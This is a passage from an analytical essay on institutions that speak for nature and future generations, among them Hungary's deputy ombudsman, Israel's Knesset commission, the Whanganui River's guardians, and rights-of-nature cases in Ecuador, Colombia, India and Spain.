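| Give opinions on long-term local plans | Yes | No, the Commissioner does this |
| Propose new laws or amendments | Yes | Yes |

Nobody inherited the powers against polluters. Krajnyák notes that Fülöp had seldom used them, partly because doing so came close to doing the environmental authorities' work. The loss is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but not trivial. Tóth Ambrusné had found that merely announcing an investigation sometimes made people take environmental interests seriously, and an announcement is less frightening when it comes from someone who cannot go to court.

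The deputy did gain a better mandate. Fülöp had pressed for the new constitution to mention future generations, and it does so several times. Article P declares natural resources, native species and cultural assets the nation's common heritage, which the state and everyone else must preserve for future generations. A forest or a historic building therefore falls within the deputy's remit even if no one has complained about it.

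Later deputies have used this wording. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on a joint brief from the Commissioner and the deputy when it ruled on the sale of land in Natura 2000 areas, the EU's network of protected nature sites. It held that selling such land without a legal guarantee of its protection violated Article P. The judges added that biodiversity deserves protection in its own right as well as for its usefulness to people, which is close to what Stone wanted from American courts. In 2018 the President of the Republic used the deputy's arguments to challenge a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells, and the Court found the law unconstitutional. The deputy could not have brought either case without another office-holder who was willing to cooperate.

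### The deputy after the 2026 election

Fidesz lost power in April 2026, when the Tisza party won a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the constitution. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, called on the holders of eight high offices to resign, including the President of the Republic and the president of the Constitutional Court. *A közjogi tisztségviselők elmozdításával kapcsolatos nemzetközi sztenderdek és jogi lehetőségek* (2026), a background paper by the human rights group Magyar Helsinki Bizottság, lists the eight offices, and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights is not among them. The post of deputy commissioner for future generations was still in the constitution when the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, published the text in June as *Magyarország Alaptörvénye* (2026). A further amendment, which Népszava's *Gajdos László* (2026) discussed in July, ended the term of the Constitutional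 Court's president. Gyula Bándi, who became deputy commissioner for future generations in 2017, was still in office in late November.

By then, two of Bándi's proposals had reached the Constitutional Court. Portfolio's *Két, még az Orbán-kormány ügyében hozott jogszabály miatt fordult Alkotmánybírósághoz az ombudsman* (2026) traced the dispute behind one of them to 2022, when the Fidesz government issued an emergency decree allowing much more clear-cutting of forests, saying people needed firewood. Opposition MPs challenged the decree, but the Court did not rule on the substance for three years. In 2025 parliament turned the decree into a law. The President vetoed it, partly because weaker nature protection might be unconstitutional, but parliament corrected only the formal errors and kept the rules allowing more clear-cutting. The Court then closed the MPs' case because the decree no longer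 existed. The other proposal concerned a decree that makes it easier to extract oil and gas in Natura 2000 areas, even where this would significantly affect strictly protected species.

Only the Commissioner could take these complaints to the Court. Imre Juhász, a former constitutional judge, did so on 28 October 2026, according to Infostart's *Két természetvédelmi szabályozást is megtámadott az alapvető jogok biztosa* (2026). Portfolio linked the step to Juhász's arrival as head of the office, although he had arrived more than a year earlier. In a February interview, Magyar Nemzet's *Súlyos alkotmányos kérdés merült fel a választások kapcsán* (2026), he said he had already asked the Court to settle a dispute about political advertising, so he could act quickly on some questions. The forest petition may have taken longer to prepare, or may have been easier to file once the government responsible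 for the rules had gone.

With his old powers, Fülöp could have petitioned the Court in 2022 without asking anyone. This might not have saved many trees, because the Court has no deadline for ruling on petitions from MPs or the Commissioner and could have waited until after the logging. It left the MPs' petition undecided for three years.

### Israel's power to ask for time

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001, and Shlomo Shoham became its commissioner. He examined bills that might affect future generations and made recommendations, which the Knesset could ignore. He could also demand information from state agencies and delay bills, but he could not take polluters to court.

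The commissioner could ask a parliamentary committee for a reasonable time to collect data and assess a bill, and the chair might then have to postpone the discussion. Shoham also claimed the right to give an informed opinion when the law required the Knesset to decide by a fixed date. Suppose a committee has to approve a package of measures by 31 December, and on 15 December the commissioner asks for a month to study one clause. The committee cannot give him the month and still meet its deadline, so the easiest way out may be to drop the clause or change it to suit him. Formally, the commissioner had at most a suspensive veto, a power to delay a decision but not block it for good. Krajnyák writes that it amounted in practice to an informal veto over legislation, and that the commissioner did not hesitate to use this bargaining power.

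Shoham's term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission in 2007. According to Krajnyák, it did so because the commission was expensive and members feared that it had received too much authority to interfere in their work. Her account is brief, names no bill that Shoham delayed, and relies on a 2021 work that he co-wrote. As a former commissioner, he has some reason to remember his office as powerful and to think that it was abolished for its power rather than its cost.

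### Do strong powers shorten an office's life?

Israel's experience supports the claim that the power to delay decisions makes an office more likely to be abolished. The Knesset members whose work Shoham delayed could abolish his office, and they did soon after his term ended. But the cost of the commission may have mattered as much. Israel never had a cheap commission with the same powers, or an expensive one that only gave advice, so there is no comparison that would separate the two causes.

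Hungary does not seem to be a second example, because the reform that abolished Fülöp's separate office also abolished those of the three less powerful ombudsmen, who covered civil rights, data protection and minority rights. A government that only wanted to remove a troublesome environmental commissioner had no need to reorganise the other offices too. The better explanation is that a party with a two-thirds majority was rebuilding the state and preferred fewer independent critics, or at least fewer separate ones.

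Some evidence points the other way. Fülöp said that there had been an attempt to abolish his office entirely, and that hundreds of civic groups, religious organisations and some political forces had saved the deputy's post. He also had opponents with money at stake, since the developer or the local council usually questioned his right to investigate a large investment. Those opponents would have welcomed the loss of his powers against polluters, but there is no evidence that they brought about the merger. Perhaps strong powers did not cause the reform but were the first thing removed once it was under way.

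A wider comparison supports the claim slightly more. Krajnyák describes eight national institutions that the UN Secretary-General singled out in a 2013 report. Hungary's and Israel's had the clearest powers to stop or delay decisions, and neither lasted in that form. New Zealand's environment commissioner, which dates from 1986, mainly investigates and advises. Finland's Committee for the Future works as a think tank inside parliament, and Canada's commissioner reports on whether departments meet their targets. All three were still operating when she wrote, as were Norway's ombudsman for children and Germany's parliamentary advisory council. The eighth was an earlier Welsh commissioner, whom the present one replaced in 2015, so weak offices disappear too. Eight cases are very few, and the survivors differ from Hungary's and Israel's institutions in more than their powers. Most of them look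 after the environment, children or sustainable development in general, and Finland's committee consists of MPs, who are unlikely to feel that it interferes with parliament.

The claim is most convincing for a commissioner who can disrupt the timetable of the parliament that created the office, and much weaker for one who can take public bodies or companies to court. The Senedd committee proposed letting the Welsh commissioner start legal challenges, a power much closer to Fülöp's than to Shoham's, so Israel's experience is a poor reason to reject the proposal.

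## The Whanganui River: two people who speak for a legal person

The commissioners in Wales, Hungary and Israel spoke mainly for future generations. In New Zealand, two people speak for the Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 and can own land, owe money and go to court in its own name. Parliament adopted the arrangement to settle a dispute with Māori that had lasted more than a century, though it is famous as a way to protect nature.

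### The claim to the river

The Whanganui rises in the central North Island and is the longest navigable river in New Zealand. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and the iwi (tribes) and hapū (kin groups within a tribe) along the river have maintained ever since that they never willingly gave up their rights in the river. In the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the Crown (now the New Zealand state) admits to many wrongs. From the mid-1880s it removed eel and lamprey weirs so that steamboats could pass, and some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A 1903 law declared that the beds of all navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later, without consulting Whanganui Iwi, the Crown set up the Tongariro hydroelectric scheme, which diverts the river's headwaters.

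Between 1938 and 1962 the iwi fought for the riverbed through a series of courts and a Royal Commission. Several findings confirmed that they had held the bed in 1840 under their own customs, but the Crown kept it. The Crown now acknowledges that the claimants had to argue in terms of English law. They saw the river as one indivisible whole, but they claimed the bed because English law recognised title to a riverbed. Like the planner's formula in the dam example, the law had no way to account for the river as a whole.

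The Act gives legal force to *Ruruku Whakatupua* (2014), the deed of settlement that the Crown and Whanganui Iwi signed, and contains the Crown's apology. In return, the settlement of the river claims is final, and no court or tribunal can reopen them, though courts can still interpret the Act. Land claims went through separate negotiations. The last of the four large groups in the region settled in September 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026).

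The Act therefore has two purposes, redress for Whanganui Iwi and the health of the river, and it could achieve one without the other. For example, an apology matters to Whanganui Iwi even if the number of eels in the river never changes.

### The river in law

The legal person is called Te Awa Tupua. The Act describes it as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes the river's physical and metaphysical elements. It covers the main channel, the tributaries, and the connected lakes and wetlands. This deals with Stone's worry that one guardian might sue for a stream and another for the river system that contains it.

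The Act then sets out four values, called Tupua te Kawa, which serve as the guardians' mandate:

- The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance, both for the iwi and hapū and for the river's other communities.
- The river flows from the mountains to the sea as one living whole.
- "I am the River and the River is me": the iwi and hapū have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health.
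- Small and large streams form one river, whose many communities work together for its health.

Under these values, officials must consider the river's wholeness, whether or not anyone would miss it. But nobody could derive a quantity such as a minimum flow or a pollution limit from them, so the guardians have to combine them with scientific advice and their own judgement.

The Crown's parts of the riverbed now belong to Te Awa Tupua, which cannot sell or mortgage them. But any stretch that had been in a national park, reserve or conservation area immediately regained that status, and conservation law still applies there instead of the guardians' powers as landowner. This limits the guardians considerably, because nearly half of the river's catchment is conservation land, according to the Māori Affairs Committee's report on the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* (2016).

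### Te Pou Tupua

The river cannot act for itself, so its guardian, Te Pou Tupua, exercises all of the river's rights and duties. Two people share this office. They speak for the river, uphold its status and values, protect its health, look after its land and take part in official proceedings that affect it.

The iwi with interests in the river nominate one person, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and invite comments. The two sides then jointly appoint both people for three years and can reappoint them. Removing either person also requires the agreement of both sides.

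This joint rule protects the guardians from a hostile government better than Welsh or Hungarian rules protect a commissioner. Welsh ministers choose the commissioner, and a Hungarian party with two-thirds of the seats could reorganise Fülöp's office without anyone else's consent. A New Zealand minister needs the iwi's agreement to dismiss even the Crown's own nominee, although Parliament could still legislate to abolish the office.

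Until an amendment in 2022, either side could leave a seat empty at the end of a guardian's term by refusing to agree on a successor. Now a guardian whose term has ended stays in office until the two sides reappoint or replace them. A side that likes the current guardian can therefore keep them in office longer by delaying the decision.

NZ Herald described Te Pou Tupua as a single role that represents neither the Crown nor iwi. The deed supports this, since the two people must act in the river's interests "and for no other purpose". It also requires them to act jointly and by agreement. If the river had grounds to sue the Crown, the Crown's nominee could therefore block the case, and the iwi's nominee could likewise block a case against an iwi.

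The Crown and the iwi appointed the first two guardians, Dame Tariana Turia and the tribal historian Turama Hawira, in August 2017, according to Scoop's *Historic Inauguration Ceremony Welcomes Te Pou Tupua*. Turia stepped down in 2021 and Keria Ponga took her place, RNZ reported in *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* (2021).

The guardians must publish an annual report, which the Auditor-General checks and a minister presents to Parliament. They must also set up ways to consult the iwi and hapū and report to them. Under the deed, the Crown pays NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years towards their fees, advisers and administration. This is small for a whole river system, but a minister cannot simply cut it after an unwelcome decision. The guardians normally get their administrative support from Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi, so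 they depend day to day on one of the parties.

### Advisers, a strategy group and a fund

Three advisers, known together as Te Karewao, support the guardians. Ngā Tāngata Tiaki appoints one, the other iwi appoint another, and local councils appoint the third. When a question concerns only one part of the river, the iwi and hapū of that part add a fourth.

A larger group, Te Kōpuka, writes a strategy for the river. It can have 17 members: six from the iwi, four from the councils, and one each for the conservation department, the Fish and Game Council, the electricity company Genesis Energy, environmental groups, tourism, recreation and the primary industries. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, 75% of those voting can decide, which is 13 votes if all 17 vote. In that case, the six iwi members could block a proposal together, but they would need seven others to pass one.

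The strategy must identify threats to the river's health and recommend what to do about them. Councils must consider their plans in light of it, but can decide whether to change anything.

The guardians have more control over Te Korotete, a fund that the Crown set up with NZ$30 million to support the river's health. Anyone except a government department can apply for a grant. The guardians must ask their advisers for recommendations, but they make the final decision without having to persuade a council or a court.

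### How strongly the values bind officials

Under some laws, anyone making a decision that affects the river must "recognise and provide for" its status and values, which means acting on them. Under other laws, decision-makers need only "have particular regard to" them, which means considering them seriously before deciding.

The deed listed 25 laws for the stronger duty, including those on conservation, fisheries and national parks, and only two for the weaker one. But the shorter list covers many of the decisions that matter most to a developer. New Zealand's main planning law, the Resource Management Act 1991 (RMA), is on both lists. The stronger duty applies when a council writes a regional or district plan under the RMA, and the weaker one applies when it decides on a resource consent, a permit for a particular project.

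Suppose a company had applied under the RMA to build the dam from the opening example on the Whanganui. If the application was likely to go to a public process, the council would have had to inform the guardians, Te Pou Tupua, consult them about the hearing panel, and consider a register of suitable people, including some with knowledge of tikanga (Māori customary law and practice). The panel could still have approved the dam, provided it had particular regard to the river as a living whole and explained in its decision how it had done so.

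Under the Act, neither duty removes a decision-maker's discretion, and both must fit the purpose of the law under which the decision is made. Officials may, however, treat the river's status and values as "determining factors". The Act therefore helps officials who already sympathise with the river more than it restrains the rest. A panel would have secure legal grounds to refuse the dam for the river's sake, but if it wanted to approve the dam, it would mainly have to explain its decision carefully.

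When a council decides on a resource consent, it normally disregards harm to anyone who has agreed to the project in writing. But even if Te Pou Tupua agrees, the council must still consider every effect on the river. Stone had complained that landowners could give up an injunction in return for a polluter's money. The council's duty to consider these effects prevents a guardian's signature from similarly excluding harm to the river from the decision.

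### What the Act leaves untouched

The Act makes the river a legal person but leaves many existing rights in place. Under section 16, it does not change existing private property rights in the river, or any rights to water, fish or plants, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise. Under section 46, the transfer of the riverbed does not affect public access, existing resource consents or the existing rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies.

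Section 46 also says that nobody needs Te Pou Tupua's consent to use water, which includes taking, damming and diverting it. A council may treat the guardians as an affected party when someone applies for a water consent. Using the riverbed, however, may require the guardians' consent. The company in the dam example might therefore need their permission to put concrete on the riverbed, but not to dam the water.

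These provisions leave the Tongariro diversion in place. The deed also lists existing consents among the matters that the riverbed settlement does not affect. In the Act, however, the Crown acknowledges that Whanganui Iwi consider the diversion inconsistent with their tikanga, and that it "remains a significant grievance". Although the Act treats the river as indivisible, the river's guardians cannot use it to recover the headwaters. Their best chance to argue for more water would be when the existing consents expire and someone has to apply for new ones.

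The diversion also exposes a problem with Stone's suggestion that a guardian should preserve a natural object as it was when it gained its rights. The scheme was already diverting water in 2017, so a guardian who followed that rule would defend the condition that the iwi object to.

### Closing the river for the Tira Hoe Waka

Whanganui Iwi have used the Act to keep tourists off parts of the river for a few days each year. Since the late 1980s, descendants of the river tribes have paddled from Taumarunui to Whanganui on a two-week journey called the Tira Hoe Waka. As traffic on the river grew, tourists began to approach the paddlers during their own discussions.

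Te Ao Māori News' *‘The only noise is ourselves’* (2026) describes the iwi's response. About two years earlier, Ngā Tāngata Tiaki had used the Act's provision on customary activities for the first time. The trust now reserves stretches of the river for the paddlers for up to three days at a time. Tourists, canoeists and jetboat operators have to stay away, and the restrictions also cover government campsites.

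By 30 November, the trust must tell the authorities what activities it plans for the next year, and roughly where and when. The authorities may not then permit anything at those places and times that would prevent or seriously harm the activities, unless the trust agrees. The trust confirms the exact dates at least 20 working days in advance, and the authorities announce them to the public.

Nancy Tuaine, the trust's chief executive, said the biggest change was the peace, which had made an immense difference to the paddlers' ability to speak to the river. The trust asked for the closures, so her enthusiasm is unsurprising, but she is also well placed to know whether the interruptions have stopped. The closures give the iwi's relationship with the river priority over other people's holidays and businesses for a few days.

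However, the trust made this decision, not Te Pou Tupua. The decision rested on a right that the Act gives to members of Whanganui Iwi, and Parliament could have granted that right without making the river a legal person. The decision is good evidence that the settlement has given the iwi something of practical value, but weak evidence of what guardians can achieve.

### Measuring the river's condition

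The NZ Department of Conservation and the Ngāti Hāua Iwi Trust recently surveyed 16 sites in the catchment, partly by looking for DNA that animals leave in the water. Torrentfish and longfin eels had reached a site 297 km from the sea, according to the department's *Fish go to great lengths in the Whanganui River* (2026). The Manganui-o-te-Ao tributary system contained seven threatened species.

The survey can help people decide where to remove culverts that block migrating fish. It cannot show whether the river has become healthier since 2017, because it records which species were present at one time, and the eels may have reached the same place ten years earlier. Detecting a trend would require repeated measurements of fish numbers, water quality and flow at the same sites.

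Even a clear improvement in the river's health would be hard to credit to the guardians, because rainfall, farming and fences along the banks also affect it. A comparison with similar rivers that are not legal persons would help to separate these causes. A lack of improvement would be equally hard to interpret, since the Act preserved existing water consents. The deed provided NZ$1 million to set up the new arrangements, including a study of the river's current health, which could serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

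Such data would not capture some of the Act's aims. The Act defines health and well-being to include social, cultural and economic health as well as environmental health. A quiet journey for the paddlers counts towards the river's well-being, and a jetboat operator's income may too. The definition gives no rule for weighing a gain in one against a loss in the other.

### Amendments and the new planning law

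By 10 July 2026 Parliament had amended the Act several times but had not changed the river's status, its values or the limits in section 16. Apart from the rule on expired terms, most amendments updated references to other laws. In December 2024 the Fast-track Approvals Act added an entry to the list of laws that carry the stronger duty.

Replacing the RMA could matter much more, because many of the guardians' chances to take part come from RMA procedures. In September 2026, Parliament passed two laws that will replace more than 100 planning documents with 17 regional plans, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026). The new system should be operating by 2030. Councils will keep processing consents under the RMA during the transition, according to the New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026).

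The government estimates that about 45% of the consent applications required under the RMA could disappear. If an activity near the Whanganui no longer needs a consent, the council will have no application to send to Te Pou Tupua and no written decision to explain. But the government also wants to settle more big questions in advance, through national policy and regional plans. Plans carried the stronger duty under the RMA. If that duty applies in full to the new plans, the guardians could gain influence by getting involved early. Otherwise, they could lose influence over both the plans and individual projects.

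The government has also decided that existing agreements on how iwi take part in council planning will not transfer to the new system. The New Zealand Government's *Better planning for growth and environment* (2026) explains that ministers were worried by how quickly these agreements were increasing, with eight in late 2025 and several dozen more signed or started since. Councils may instead make narrower agreements, which can cover the processes needed to carry out Treaty settlements. Whanganui Iwi have a settlement in law, so their position is probably safer than that of iwi who relied on an agreement with a council.

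### One people's values in a shared catchment

The Act acknowledges that the recognition of Te Awa Tupua is based on the tikanga and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi. Yet officials must consider its values when they make decisions about everyone in the catchment, including a farmer who sees the river as a water supply and does not believe it has metaphysical elements.

An elected Parliament passed the Act, but this is only a modest defence, since a majority could write almost any group's values into law. A better defence is that for more than a century, the Crown ran the river according to a different people's ideas, which treated the riverbed as property and weirs as obstacles to steamboats. Whanganui Iwi had not agreed to those ideas either. Returning to the old law would not have been neutral, and the Crown had a particular obligation to people whose rights it had ignored. This argument would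 not justify adopting one group's values for a river with no such history.

The settlement also gives other residents a role. Two of the four values mention the river's other communities, and farmers, tourism businesses and a power company are represented in Te Kōpuka. When the group first met, the NZ Herald quoted Don Cameron, who represented the Ruapehu district, as saying that members would be there for the river's health and not for the interests of their own groups. Nicola Patrick, from the regional council, pointed out that iwi and hapū would take part in deciding how to apply the values. This matters because the values are so general that whoever interprets them has much of the power.

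The burden on the farmer is small so far, because the duties to consider the values fall on officials and the farmer keeps existing property rights and consents. A canoeist who finds the river closed has a more direct complaint, though the closure lasts only a few days.

Some of the strongest doubts came from other Māori. The "one people" whose values the Act adopts is a group of peoples who do not always agree. Ngāti Maniapoto, Ngāti Hāua and the Uenuku Charitable Trust told the Māori Affairs Committee that they would have too little say in managing the river. Four Maniapoto hapū had already complained to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims against the Crown, that the settlement included, without their authority, waters that Maniapoto alone had managed. The committee replied that all iwi with interests in the river could help appoint the guardians' advisers, take part in Te Kōpuka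 and apply for grants, and that the settlement did not extinguish other iwi's claims. These provisions give other iwi a role, but they do not address the hapū's complaint that nobody had asked their permission.

*The limits of legal personhood* (Simon, 2026) criticises the settlement on different grounds, arguing that Te Awa Tupua will be no more than a "bicultural compromise" unless it becomes a way for Māori to exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters. The water provisions support this argument, since the guardians can speak against a new diversion but cannot block it. Parliament could require the guardians' consent for new uses of water. The guardians could then block a future dam, and the valley's other residents would have a much stronger reason to demand a say in choosing them.

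## Ecuador, Colombia, India and Spain: who else may speak for nature

Only Te Pou Tupua can act in the name of the Whanganui River, so a hapū or an environmental group that disagrees with the guardians can argue with them but cannot sue as the river. In Ecuador, by contrast, anyone can go to court for nature. Colombia's Constitutional Court gave the Atrato River one guardian from the government and one from the communities along its banks. A court in northern India chose senior officials to speak for the Ganges and the Yamuna. Spain set up three bodies for a lagoon and also let anyone sue on its behalf.

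### Ecuador: anyone may sue

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature the right to exist and to maintain its cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Under Article 71, "any person, community, people or nationality" can demand that public authorities respect these rights. They don't have to prove that they were injured themselves, which the Sierra Club failed to prove in the Mineral King case.

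The Constitutional Court of Ecuador decided an important test case in *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), which concerned Los Cedros, a 6,400-hectare cloud forest that the state had protected since 1994. In March 2017 the mining ministry granted two concessions there to the state mining company, ENAMI, and in December the environment ministry approved the first phase of exploration. The municipality of Cotacachi sued the environment minister and the head of ENAMI on the forest's behalf in November 2018.

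If Ecuador had relied on a single official guardian, the environment ministry would have been an obvious choice, but in this case the ministry defended the permit. The defendants argued that nobody had harmed the forest because the companies had only begun to explore. The first judge took eight days to dismiss the case as an administrative matter. In 2019 an appeal court partly sided with the municipality, but only because nobody had properly consulted local communities. The Constitutional Court then ruled for the forest by seven votes to two on 10 November 2021.

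At its hearing the Court listened to specialists in orchids and bats, community leaders, mining companies and the national Chamber of Mines. The main attraction of open standing is that people who disagree about what a forest needs can put their evidence to a judge. Agustín Grijalva, the judge who drafted the ruling, writes in *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment* (2025) that judges must examine the arguments impartially.

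The Court also had to decide what would count as harm to a forest. It reasoned that an ecosystem can withstand disturbance up to a limit, beyond which it can no longer renew itself. This gives a guardian a way to measure harm that doesn't depend on whether anyone would miss the forest. However, it favours the existing ecosystem, much as Stone did. Nobody knew where the limit lay for Los Cedros, so the Court relied on the precautionary principle. Judges must ask whether an activity risks serious and irreversible damage and whether the science is uncertain. If both are true, the state must take effective protective measures in time.

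Judge Enrique Herrería Bonnet agreed with the result but objected that this test could block activities a country needs, because scientific debate almost never ends. He would have looked for credible signs that mining could wipe out species, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles, and he found them at Los Cedros. Two other judges in the majority, Karla Andrade Quevedo and Daniela Salazar Marín, asked why the forest needed its own recognition when the Court had previously protected nature as one complex whole. Their question matters more when anyone can sue, because two people could claim to speak for overlapping parts of nature and want opposite things.

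The Court confirmed the cancellation of the permits and banned mining and all other extraction in the forest. It ordered ENAMI and its partners to remove anything they had built and pay for replanting. It told the environment ministry to lead work on a management plan with nearby residents, local governments and scientists, and told the Ombudsman's Office (Defensoría del Pueblo) to visit every quarter. It did not appoint a permanent guardian, so the ministry that had approved the exploration became responsible for much of the forest's protection. The Ombudsman's Office was still checking on the plan 13 months later, according to its *Informe sobre el cumplimiento del plan participativo para el manejo y cuidado* (2022).

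*El impacto de los derechos de la naturaleza*, a 2024 report by the MOTH programme at New York University's law school, concluded that even convincing rulings like this one are not enough by themselves. In July 2025 the Ecuadorian government gave critics another reason to worry by merging the environment ministry with the ministry for energy and mines, though the right to sue survived the merger. That November, voters rejected a proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, so Article 71 stayed in place.

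Article 71 formally excludes nobody, but it provides no money or lawyers. Cotacachi had a municipal legal department and could afford to appeal. Residents can sue too. In 2019 people living near the Aquepi River sued the national water agency and the provincial government over the amount of water allocated from it, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Ecuador Constitutional Court Case*. People who live beside a river usually need its water, and in Los Cedros the Court found violations of the neighbours' rights as well as the forest's. Open standing probably works best for places that people nearby already depend on, because a remote swamp that nobody uses may have no plaintiff, even if it has full constitutional rights.

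### Colombia: the state and the communities together

The Atrato flows through Chocó, a poor and very biodiverse region where illegal miners dredge rivers for gold and process it with mercury. A researcher told the Constitutional Court that 80 randomly sampled residents of Quibdó, the regional capital, had an average mercury level of 13 parts per million. The mining took place several kilometres away, and he attributed the mercury to contaminated fish. Tierra Digna, a Colombian legal centre, brought the case for Afro-Colombian and Indigenous community organisations.

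On 10 November 2016 the Court held that the authorities had violated these communities' rights to life, health, water, food, culture and territory by failing to deal with illegal mining. It also recognised the river, its basin and its tributaries as a holder of rights. The Court gave the government and the communities a month to choose one guardian each. The two guardians then had to set up a commission with an advisory team, and invite WWF Colombia and the Humboldt Institute, a state biodiversity research body, to join the team.

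Minambiente's *Decreto 1148 de 2017* (2017) made the environment ministry the river's legal representative. The communities did not want a single person in charge of their side, so seven organisations each chose a woman and a man, for a total of 14 community guardians. This is a sensible answer to Young's worry that one representative silences part of the group, although the 14 must first agree among themselves and then deal with the ministry.

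The Court set no rule for what happens if the ministry and the communities disagree, although they have good reasons to. The environment ministry, one of the river's guardians, was a defendant in the case, and its failures were among those that led to the ruling. It also keeps its other duties and its place in the government, whereas the Crown's nominee on the Whanganui must act only for the river.

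The communities can at least complain to a supervisory body. The Court told the Inspector General's office to coordinate monitoring with the Ombudsman and the Comptroller General, with help from a panel of experts, and to report every six months to an administrative court in Bogotá and to the Constitutional Court. In the Rama Judicial's *Auto de verificación de cumplimiento No. 004* (2020), the Bogotá court examined whether the ministry was doing its job as the river's representative.

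The Court gave the authorities a year to design and start a plan to clean up the water, and six months to start another to eradicate illegal mining. It also ordered them to commission studies of mercury poisoning and establish environmental indicators to track whether the river was improving. It did not give the guardians a fixed annual budget like Te Pou Tupua's.

People who earn their living from illegal mining had no seat of their own, even though many of them live in the same region. The Court did require a plan to replace their lost income, and it told the authorities to respect the small-scale mining that local communities had practised for centuries. Somebody still has to decide where traditional mining ends and illegal mining begins, which may be harder for a guardian who lives in a mining village than for an official in Bogotá.

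Almost ten years after the ruling, illegal mining was still the main source of water pollution, according to Rojas Lemus and Hinestroza Cuesta's (2026) study of the regional environmental authority's compliance. Continued mining is better evidence of failure than persistent mercury, since the Humboldt Institute had told the Court that mercury can remain for more than 70 years without treatment. But the guardians may not be to blame, because a different choice of guardian would hardly have changed the conditions in Chocó. Judges could cancel a state company's permits in Los Cedros, but illegal miners in Chocó have none, and some of the gold finances armed groups.

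Critics also dispute what the authorities are trying to restore. The Court took what it called a biocultural approach, treating the river and the way of life along it as one thing. Nemogá Soto, Amaris Álvarez and Lizarazo Cortés (2026), in *Cooptación del enfoque biocultural y de los derechos bioculturales en el cumplimiento*, argue that this approach has been co-opted as the state carries out the ruling. One of them sits on the ruling's expert committee, so he knows the process from inside but also has a stake in how people judge it. Their criticism shows how a community can have a seat beside the government and still lose control of what terms such as "biocultural" mean.

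### India: officials as guardians

On 20 March 2017, the High Court of Uttarakhand declared in *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* that the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries were legal persons with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. The judges used a power that lets courts protect those who cannot look after themselves. They also drew on earlier rulings that a Hindu idol can own property, the legal publisher SCC Online reported.

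The court named three people as the rivers' "human face", according to the order quoted in *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. They were the director of Namami Gange, the national programme to clean up the Ganges; Uttarakhand's Chief Secretary, who runs the state's civil service; and its Advocate General, who is the state government's lawyer. If the rivers' representatives had sued Uttarakhand for allowing sewage into the water, one of them, the Advocate General, would normally have been defending the state.

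Nobody on this list represented the people who farm, fish or worship along the rivers, or the other states the rivers flow through. The order did not explain how the three officials should settle disagreements, and it gave them no separate budget. The court's aims could conflict. SCC Online notes that the court also wanted a management board for the Ganges, for purposes that included irrigation, hydropower and industry. A guardian following this order would have struggled to know whether to oppose the dam from the opening example.

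The same court soon made a similar order for glaciers, lakes, forests and other natural features. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, reported that this time the guardians also included the head of a judicial academy and M. C. Mehta, a well-known environmental lawyer. Mehta's inclusion was an improvement, since he had spent decades suing governments over pollution. In a later case about cruelty to animals, the court made every citizen of Uttarakhand a guardian of the animal kingdom, SCC Online reported. Telling all citizens to act as parents to all animals does not give any one citizen a clear job, even though the order sounds like Ecuador's rule.

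Uttarakhand asked the Supreme Court to overturn the order on the Ganges and Yamuna. The state pointed out that the rivers also cross other states and asked who would pay for flood damage. If a river has the liabilities of a living person, a family that loses its home might sue the river, and the Chief Secretary would have to answer for it. This was a fair legal question, because the High Court had created the liabilities without saying who would fund them.

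On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered a petition from the state government, which employed two of the three guardians. Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017), a blog post, criticises the press for misreporting this one-sentence decision. The stay was temporary, and the court did not rule that a river can never be a legal person. But the guardians had held their new role for less than four months, too short a time to show how well they would have done it.

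### Spain: three bodies, and anyone else

The Mar Menor is a large saltwater lagoon on Spain's south-eastern coast. Fertiliser from nearby farms has fed algae in the water, and large numbers of fish died in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed a citizens' proposal to give the lagoon legal rights, and parliament adopted it as Law 19/2022.

The law divides the guardian's work among three bodies. A Committee of Representatives proposes measures to protect the lagoon and checks whether the authorities respect its rights. It has 13 members: three from the national government, three from the regional government and seven from the public, who initially came from the group that had campaigned for the law. A Monitoring Commission includes people from local councils and groups such as farmers, fishers, environmentalists and young people. A Scientific Committee advises the other two and identifies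 indicators of the lagoon's condition.

The seven members of the public can outvote both governments if they vote together and decisions need only a simple majority. A ministry is therefore less likely to capture the committee than in Colombia, but the campaigners had a strong position at the start. A farmer could reasonably complain that the people who had argued for the law also had most of the votes on the lagoon's main committee, while farmers' representatives sat on another body. The Scientific Committee is a partial safeguard, since a claim about nitrates is easier to check than a claim about what the lagoon would want.

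Under Article 6, anyone can sue in the lagoon's name without going through these bodies. A plaintiff who wins can recover the cost of lawyers, experts and witnesses. This reduces the advantage that open standing gives to wealthy organisations, but a resident still needs enough money, or a willing lawyer, to start a case that might fail.

MPs from Vox, a right-wing party, challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024. In February 2025, more than two years after parliament created the three bodies, the government approved more detailed rules for them. In 2021, before the lagoon had any rights, the environment ministry had already announced the main restoration programme, worth almost €500 million, so the lagoon's guardians should not get credit for that spending.

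### One voice or many

Suppose that 20 groups could sue over the dam from the opening example and each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one sues is

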